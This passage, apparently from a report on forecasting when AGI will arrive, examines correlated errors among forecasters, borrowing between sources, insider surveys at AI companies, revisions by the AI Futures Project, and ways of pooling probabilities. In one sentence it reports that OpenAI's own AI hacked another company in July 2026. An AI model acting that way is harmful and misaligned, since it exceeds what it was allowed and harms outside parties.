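The formula applies to averages, and a median can behave differently. In an example from *The Phases of Hierarchy*, there is some chance that everyone copies the same answer, and otherwise they all judge independently. If that chance is 10%, the correlation is 0.1 and the effective number can't exceed ten. But the other 90% of the time, the majority of a large crowd would almost always be right if each member were right more often than not. The same correlation can therefore come from a moderate shared error every time or a serious one occasionally. AGI will arrive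 only once, and nobody can tell in advance whether the forecasts for it share a serious error.

### Who borrowed from whom?

Some XPT teams cited other people's forecasts as reasons for their own. One team counted forecasts by the Metaculus community, Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra among the stronger arguments for an early date, and suggested it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to them. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Her median was 2050 in her 2020 report and 2040 in a 2022 update.

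On the question about Nick Bostrom's verdict, the same team cited the fall in Metaculus's dates, the AI Impacts survey, Cotra's update, and Holden Karnofsky's forecast of about 50% by 2060. But Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had based his forecast partly on expert surveys and Cotra's model. The team was therefore using both Cotra's view and the surveys twice, once directly and once through Karnofsky.

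Most of the examples of borrowing that Hadshar quotes come from this one team, and the borrowing doesn't seem to have determined the tournament's result. The superforecasters' date of 2060 was 20 years later than Metaculus's date for strong AGI at the time, so they can't have deferred to Metaculus very much.

The Forecasting Research Institute put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and got about a 20% chance that developers could afford enough computing power for transformative AI by 2050. This nearly matches the 20.5% chance superforecasters gave that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then, but the two figures aren't fully independent because the same group supplied some of the model's inputs. The estimate of how much computing power is needed came from Cotra, whose own 2020 figure for 2050 was about 46%.

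Samotsvety based its 2023 definition of AGI on a Metaculus question, according to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. Sharing a definition makes the forecasts easier to compare and doesn't mean that one copied the other's date, but any flaw in the definition affects both. Eli Lifland also took part in Samotsvety's exercise, co-writes the AI Futures Project's forecasts and has been a leading forecaster on Metaculus. Treating these three sources as independent therefore counts some of his opinions more than once.

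Forecasters on Metaculus can also see the crowd's current date before they enter their own. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models a similar situation, in which every expert sees at least one other forecast first. For example, Ann, Ben and Cara might privately expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050. If Ben and Cara see Ann's forecast and each move halfway toward it, to 2035 and 2040, the average falls from 2040 to 2035, and Ann's opinion now has two-thirds of the weight. The range also shrinks from 20 years to ten, so the group looks more certain although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

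*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Lorenz and colleagues in which people's estimates became more similar, but no more accurate, after they saw one another's answers.

Most forecasters on Metaculus's shorter questions don't seem to copy the crowd. On yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year, the middle half of the forecasts spanned about 21 percentage points both when eight people had forecast and when 32 had. If most newcomers had been copying the crowd, that range should have narrowed. The temptation to copy is probably greater on AGI questions, where forecasters have little hope of receiving a score that would reward their own research.

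### Who chooses to forecast AGI?

People who never see each other's forecasts can still make the same mistakes if they come from the same circles. Metaculus explains that individual biases tend to balance out unless the whole group is biased in the same way. It lists effective altruism and AI among its main topics, and its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. Metaculus's AGI forecasts are a regular subject on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to improve their reasoning and often worry about AI.

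The overlap with these communities is therefore probably large, but nobody can say how large without demographic data. The best available figures come from the XPT, where experts were much more likely than superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetups. But Samotsvety's forecasts showed that belonging to the movement doesn't always change a forecast much.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes a related argument about professionals. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to make a career of AI, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI in particular. Experts would then give earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random. In a collection of published predictions, the median date from people working on AGI was about two decades earlier than that from other AI researchers, which was several decades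 earlier than that from people outside the field.

These gaps might come from differences in knowledge rather than selection, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so they are better read as an upper limit on selection bias. The bias matters because AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements in the collection since 2000. But correcting for it by adding decades to the experts' dates would probably have produced bad forecasts, since AI has often reached benchmarks sooner than the experts expected.

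Lifland gave little weight to Metaculus's AI forecasts, mainly because the site rewarded people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading the long report on AI risk that most of Samotsvety's members had read or skimmed. Metaculus has since replaced its points system, but someone who spends five minutes on a question still has little choice except to rely on the crowd's number or a recent headline, so shallow forecasts are also likely to be correlated.

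The available figures on activity don't settle whether Lifland was right. By 2023, Metaculus had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. That is an average of about five forecasts per person, including updates, so the typical participant wasn't rushing through all 64 questions. But a minority of very active users could still have made most of the forecasts.

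### Shared evidence

Forecasters may also agree because they have drawn sensible conclusions from the same facts. When METR publishes a longer time horizon for a new model, forecasters who follow AI see it, and many of them should change their dates. This lowers the effective number of forecasters just as copying does, because a second person who has read the same chart adds little. But when forecasters share evidence, their combined forecast is about as reliable as that evidence, rather than about as reliable as whichever person they copied.

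Metaculus's record suggests that its AI forecasts are informative. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The improvement is modest, since a forecaster who always said 71% and was right 71% of the time would score about the same. Some of these questions may have been inherently uncertain, and Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

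The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. The measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every possible cut-off ("before 2024", "before 2025" and so on). The community scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172. This is better evidence for trusting the AGI dates, since those forecasts have the same format. But these questions had all resolved by 2023, so none tests a forecast made ten or more years ahead.

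*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the tournament's 69 resolved questions and found two shared biases that cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Adding more forecasters with the same tendencies wouldn't have corrected either bias.

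Prieto also found that questions with more forecasters weren't answered more accurately, at least between about 25 and 100 people. Correlated errors would explain this well. If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, going from 25 to 100 people reduces the typical error of their average forecast by only about 3%, compared with half if the errors are independent. But 69 questions are too few to rule out other explanations, such as harder questions attracting more people.

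Groups recruited in different ways have also moved in the same direction. In 2026, Metaculus's date for strong AGI moved earlier, as did the forecasts of the people FutureSearch tracks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel raised its estimate of AI's importance. The whole change is therefore unlikely to be a fashion within one online community. But the groups aren't fully independent, because they could all read the same news and one another's forecasts.

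### How could copying be told apart from shared evidence?

One way to test for copying is to collect private forecasts first. XPT participants forecast alone before they joined a team, so the organizers could check whether members of the team that cited Metaculus later moved toward its date, and did so more than other participants. Metaculus could run a cleaner test by opening a new AGI question and showing the crowd's date to a random half of the people who arrive. Both halves would have access to the same news, so if only the half that saw the date clustered around it, that would be copying.

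A matched panel like LEAP's compares the same people's forecasts over time, so new members can't be the cause of a change. Copying still could be, since panelists can look up Metaculus between surveys. The institute could ask them which published forecasts they had seen, though people don't always know what influenced them.

Resolved questions offer another way to test whether two groups share good evidence or one is copying the other. Groups that share good evidence should both move toward the right answer, but a group that copies should also move toward the other's number when that number is wrong. Nobody can run this test on AGI forecasts yet, but Spiro used the idea to test whether AI has influenced Metaculus's forecasters.

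### AI forecasters join the crowd

Forecasting platforms were built on the assumption that participants have different information and biases. That assumption is less reliable now that many participants are AI systems trained on much the same text. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports that one start-up's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Metaculus leaves bots out of its community prediction by default, but its human forecasters can consult an AI before they answer.

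The same article reports two companies' AI systems' forecasts of whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040. One system gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The systems may have agreed because all three forecasts were sensible, rather than because the systems share a bias.

Spiro measured the similarity on a larger scale by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). He concludes that they are effectively a single source with some noise.

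The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors doesn't by itself show that they think alike. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half the questions resolved Yes, two people who independently picked random probabilities between 0% and 100% would have errors that correlated at about 0.75, though the models did better than such guessers. The comparison with 0.1–0.3 for humans doesn't settle whether the models think alike, because Spiro took that range from earlier research and didn't calculate it for individual people on the same questions.

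All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared bias. Another sign comes from a different task, in which nine AI judges labelled about 1,000 items with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two 2025 studies that found more correlated errors among more capable models.

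Spiro tested whether AI had influenced the human crowd by looking at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts had moved slightly toward the answers the models would have given. But they had also moved toward the truth, and once he allowed for that, the remaining shift toward the models' answers was small and could have been chance. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out some copying. It is also weak evidence about 2026, when AI forecasters are much better and people have more reason to listen to them.

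Spiro suggests instead that the models learned human biases from what people had written. The models were most biased toward Yes on largely the same topics as Metaculus forecasters had been before ChatGPT. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of Yes by about 25 percentage points. The comparison covers only five topics, with 16 technology questions, so his explanation is plausible but weakly supported. If he is right, someone who checks her forecast with an AI may just be comparing it with the crowd's older opinions.

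In its spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus found that combining the two best bots beat using the best one alone. Adding more bots helped little, and going beyond about ten made the results worse. Correlated errors are one possible reason, though the later additions were also weaker forecasters. The ten highest-ranked bot makers who responded to a survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The maker of the best open-source bot added xAI's Grok to his combination because its errors were less like the others'.

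Hiding other forecasters' answers is a good way to protect independence. In the same tournament, Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' answers from the bots, so the bots couldn't have copied them. The bots still finished so close to the professionals that the difference could have been luck. Hiding existing forecasts would be much harder for AGI, because an AI that researches the question online will quickly find Metaculus's date, the expert surveys and the articles that quote them.

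## How can forecasts from platforms, surveys and insiders be combined?

The newest AGI forecasts range from "already here" to the next century. The table below shows at least one from each kind of source. The row on company staff draws on a survey in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Date | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: Metaculus | July–October 2026 | One system passes the strong question's four tests | November 2030 |
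| Market: Kalshi | June 2026 | Any company announces AGI | Before 2029 (64%) |
| Superforecasters: LEAP | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 2055 (2047 if it happens this century) |
| Expert panel: LEAP | April–May 2026 | The same | About 2057 (2050 if it happens this century) |
| Researcher survey: AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
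| The same survey | October 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Company leader: Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI, undefined | None: "we're there" |
| Company staff: Anthropic | August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | None: 91% expect it by 2030 |
| Modellers: AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks | About mid-2029 (Kokotajlo), about mid-2033 (Lifland) |

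Only the two LEAP rows are forecasts for the same question. The AI Futures Project's milestone is the next closest match to LEAP's, since both are about mental work. It is harder to reach, because AI has to match the top experts rather than just outperform a very good professional, yet the project's modellers expect it more than 20 years earlier. LEAP also requires the system to be on sale at a reasonable price, and its panelists have to agree that it qualifies. Those conditions might add several years, but hardly 20, so the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

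Comparing Kalshi's row with LEAP's doesn't support that conclusion, because LEAP's panelists could still be right about 2057 even if a company announced AGI in 2028.

### What do company leaders and staff expect?

In January 2025, the leaders of AI companies expected AGI in two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that AI's takeoff had started. In July 2026, days after OpenAI's own AI had hacked another company, he claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). "Singularity" usually means a point after which AI changes the world too fast for anyone to foresee the results.

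Nobody can score statements like these because they don't specify a test. Altman also made narrower, more useful predictions in his essay. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September suggests he was right. He said 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

Anthropic's survey is a better guide to what insiders think, because it asked many of them and had a comparison group. In August 2026, the company put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults, according to a Korean summary of the results, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now, but not on what it will be able to do by 2030:

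| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The second and third rows cover only American adults who have jobs. The researchers calculated the growth rates by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so the rates are not the respondents' own forecasts. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work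 also expected more unemployment.

The 91% is the share of staff who said they expect a discovery, so it shouldn't be read as a probability. An employee who thinks the chance is 51% and one who thinks it is 99% may both say yes. If people said yes whenever they thought a discovery was more likely than not, the staff's average probability could be anything from about 46% to 96%, and the public's from about 20% to 70%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the survey how far apart the two groups' probabilities are.

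### How much is an insider's opinion worth?

Insiders see new models before anyone else, but a lead of weeks or months can't explain forecasts that differ by decades. Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Researchers who train the models may know of important results even earlier.

A bigger advantage may be that insiders use AI so heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. The staff have therefore seen what happens when a company reorganises around AI, and what gets in the way. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so human attention now limits how much the agents can achieve. But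 a company that makes AI has an unusual amount of work that suits AI, and its staff may expect other workplaces to change as quickly as theirs did.

Insiders have a financial interest in predicting early dates for AGI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, and many employees presumably own shares. Company leaders also need to attract investors. But employees have little to gain from exaggerating in an internal survey, so their answers probably reflect sincere belief more than financial interest.

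Even when people answer sincerely, their beliefs can all come from one person. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the *Washington Post* on how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the company through essays, long memos and talks to all staff twice a month. The 1,334 answers may therefore be worth only a few independent opinions.

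An optimistic forecast from someone with a reason to be optimistic is weak evidence, but a pessimistic one would be strong evidence. Suppose a company leader would have a 90% chance of predicting AGI by 2030 if it were coming by then, and a 70% chance if it weren't. A reader who thought AGI by 2030 was 30% likely should raise that to only about 36% after the leader predicts it. If the leader instead said AGI wasn't coming by 2030, the reader should drop to about 13%. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar argument about company researchers who expect AI to automate AI research soon. They give such claims little weight, but argue that if nobody in the companies thought it possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

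80,000 Hours thinks company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and guesses that AGI will come later than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. Correcting their dates this way seems fair, but it doesn't work for a leader who says AGI is already here.

### How have the modellers changed their minds?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have published their AGI dates for years, so readers can track how the same people's opinions change. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland have given since 2018. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in April 2026.

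| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around New Year 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
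| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough because he gave only the probability of AGI by 2040 (30%, then 40%). His November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", which may not be the same as the arrival of AGI.

Lifland's 2021 forecast illustrates the risk of correcting too much for bias. He assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety tend to expect AGI too soon, and put his own median at 2060. He has since moved it about 27 years earlier.

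Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecast dates later in 2025. Kokotajlo first did so in February, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland did so in July after corrections to the project's model, and again in November after seeing early results from a new model.

The return to earlier dates in 2026 came partly from data and partly from judgment. METR's measurements led Kokotajlo to think that the length of the software tasks AI can do was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had previously assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one. If task length doubles every four months, AI reaches the shorter target a little over six months sooner, so this change could account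 for roughly a third of the 18 months by which his Automated Coder date moved.

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and added two more ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, which the project estimates partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Those surveys put the speed-up at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026, so the reported gain over normal speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff exaggerated the gain by the same factor both times, the true gain also grew twelvefold, which makes the trend more trustworthy than either figure alone. But the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the earlier one is a median for some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is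 a geometric mean from an internal survey.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This should reassure other people less, because the same three forecasters chose the inputs for every method. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the output of a simple speed-up model before he set his own figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree by about four years on AGI despite using the same model. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes much of their disagreement about the Automated Coder to "a pure vibes-level difference" in how they imagine coding agents improving.

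The project's dates don't account for a government slowdown, so readers have to adjust for one themselves. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, her figure would be 0.8 × 60% = 48%.

News reports have often confused different kinds of date. *AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 scenario, took its timeline from Kokotajlo's median when he and his co-writers began writing, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, 2027 was still their most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028. The most likely year usually comes before the median because AGI could arrive very late. In early 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a newer median or model output, which exaggerated how much the forecasters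 had changed their minds.

FutureSearch's chart of named forecasters includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who also shifted to later dates during 2025. It shows when they expect AI that can do most mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. To include everyone, its author rounded the forecasts to four points in time, guessed many of the ranges, and accepted fairly loose matches to the definition. The chart is therefore better evidence of which way people moved than of how far apart their forecasts are. Several of the forecasters also work together or read each other's work closely, so their shifts aren't independent.

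### Two ways to pool probabilities

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average their probabilities. Another way is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. For two forecasts, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their odds. If the result is o, the combined probability is o / (1 + o).

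The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The average is (1% + 31%) / 2 = 16%. The geometric mean of the odds is

√(1/99 × 31/69) = 0.067

which is a probability of 0.067 / 1.067, or about 6%. The two rules give such different answers because they measure disagreement differently. In probability, 1% is only 15 points from 16%. In odds, going from 1% to 16% means multiplying by almost 19, while going from 16% to 31% means multiplying by less than 2.5.

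Averaging forecasts makes sense if each follows from a different theory and one of the theories is right. If one model gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, another gives 31%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be the correct one, her probability is 16%.

The geometric mean makes more sense when each forecaster has already weighed all the evidence they know of. It gives more weight than the average does to a confident forecast of 1%, which should mean the forecaster has strong reasons. It also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. If everyone sees a result that doubles the odds of AGI by 2030, the pooled odds double too, and the pooled forecast rises to about 12% either way. The average gives about 25% if the forecasters update first and about 28% if they pool first.

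But a careless extreme forecast can change the geometric mean a lot. If the lower forecast were 0.01%, the pooled forecast would fall to 0.7%, and a single forecast of zero would bring it to zero. The average would stay at about 15.5%. This is a serious weakness because forecasters have trouble with very small probabilities.

If two forecasters both say 70%, either rule returns 70%. But if both started at 50% and reached 70% using completely separate evidence, their combined forecast should be about 84%. For AGI, staying at 70% is more sensible because forecasters mostly rely on the same evidence.

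Neither rule helps when the forecasts are about different events. Samotsvety's 31% was for a machine passing a very demanding Turing test, which could happen years before a cautious philosopher would say that AGI exists. The 1% and 31% forecasts could therefore both be right, in which case neither 16% nor 6% would be the correct probability for either event.

### What did earlier attempts do?

In 2023, Epoch AI published one of the most careful attempts to pool AGI forecasts. Eight of its staff gave weights to ten published forecasts, according to how far they trusted each one. Epoch AI kept the five forecasts that came from explicit models apart from the five that came from human judgment. This avoids some double counting, because people's judgments may already take the models into account. The judgment-based forecasts were:

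| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 15% | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Pooled | 25% | 57% | 2045 | |

Epoch AI combined these judgment-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds and the models using a plain average, largely for the reasons given above. The models' pooled median was 2089, 44 years later than the pooled median of the judgment-based forecasts. Epoch AI gave half the weight to Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed, which had a median of 2052, and 28% to Tom Davidson's refined version of Laplace's law, which gave only a 20% chance by 2100. Because the five models' weights add up to 1, the average assumes that one of them is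 right.

Epoch AI warned that the pooled dates depend on the weights and even more on the pooling rule, mainly for the models. Its table supports this. For the judgments, the two pooling rules both give about 24% by 2030 if we apply them directly to the rounded figures. For the models, they give 29% and 24% by 2050. Staff members also chose quite different weights, ranging from 0.05 to 0.47 for Cotra's own forecast and from 0.14 to 0.40 for Metaculus.

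The review acknowledged that the forecasts defined their targets slightly differently and advised readers to treat the pooled dates with extra caution, but it didn't adjust for the differences. It also didn't discount forecasts that relied on others, as Karnofsky's did on Cotra's model and expert surveys, so some views had more influence than their weights suggest.

A review by 80,000 Hours compares the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance: 2026 for company leaders, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published researchers and 2047 for the XPT's superforecasters. Metaculus's date moved from 2027 in January 2025 to 2029 by February 2026. The charity gives every group some weight, without using a formula, and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect it much later. A 25% date suits someone deciding whether to prepare, and it depends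 less than a median on views about the distant future.

The review discusses definitions in more detail than Epoch AI's. It points out that the Metaculus question is too strict in requiring a robot and too lenient in leaving out long projects and new scientific ideas. But its table wrongly describes the XPT's and Samotsvety's definitions as the same as Metaculus's, although neither requires the model car, and Samotsvety's is a Turing test. On overlap, the review warns that the Metaculus crowd and Samotsvety both seem to attract people who are unusually interested in AI, but it leaves readers to decide how much to discount their forecasts.

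An online dashboard merges forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one date. This is convenient, and the merged date is less likely to jump when one small market does. But the three platforms' questions are about different events, so the merged date isn't a forecast of any one of them. The forecasts also aren't fully independent, since traders on Manifold's copy of the strong question can look up the Metaculus date before they bet. If the merged date moves, the reader has to check the separate forecasts to find out why.

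### Combining the forecasts step by step

Combining forecasts starts with choosing an event and keeping only the forecasts that are reasonably close to it. Someone planning an office career might choose AI that can do nearly all non-physical professional work. LEAP asked about almost exactly that. The AI Impacts question about "every task" sets a higher bar because it includes physical tasks, and it is three years old. Metaculus's strong question is a weaker match, for the reasons 80,000 Hours gives. Kalshi's contracts and Brockman's remark are about something else, so they don't belong in the combined forecast.

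The next step is to convert each forecast into a probability that AGI arrives by the end of the same year. Averaging median dates doesn't work, because some people think AGI may never arrive and a median doesn't show how uncertain they are. For the end of 2039, LEAP's experts give 20%, and its superforecasters give about 25% if their dates are spread out like the experts'. The AI Impacts survey gives about 37%, assuming the probability rises evenly from 25% in 2032 to 50% in 2047. Metaculus gives 75% by October 2036, so probably about 80% by the end of 2039.

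The next step is to find sources that share people or evidence and give them less weight. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same survey in the same month and now largely agree, so they can count as one source at about 23%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nothing slows AI down, and would need to be corrected for that before they are added to the pool. They also use Anthropic's staff surveys, so they would need a second correction if those surveys are already in the pool.

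The last step is to pool the probabilities. Both pooling rules give 47% when LEAP, AI Impacts and Metaculus are weighted equally, and 30% when Metaculus is left out. The choice of rule hardly matters here because none of the probabilities is close to 0% or 100%. Including Metaculus changes the result by 17 points, and whether to include it depends on whether its four tests are close enough to office work. If it is included and LEAP's two groups count as separate sources, the result is about 40%.

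Anyone who publishes a pooled figure should therefore also give the separate forecasts. In this example, that means reporting 47% with the range from 20% to 80%, and saying which definition goes with each end.
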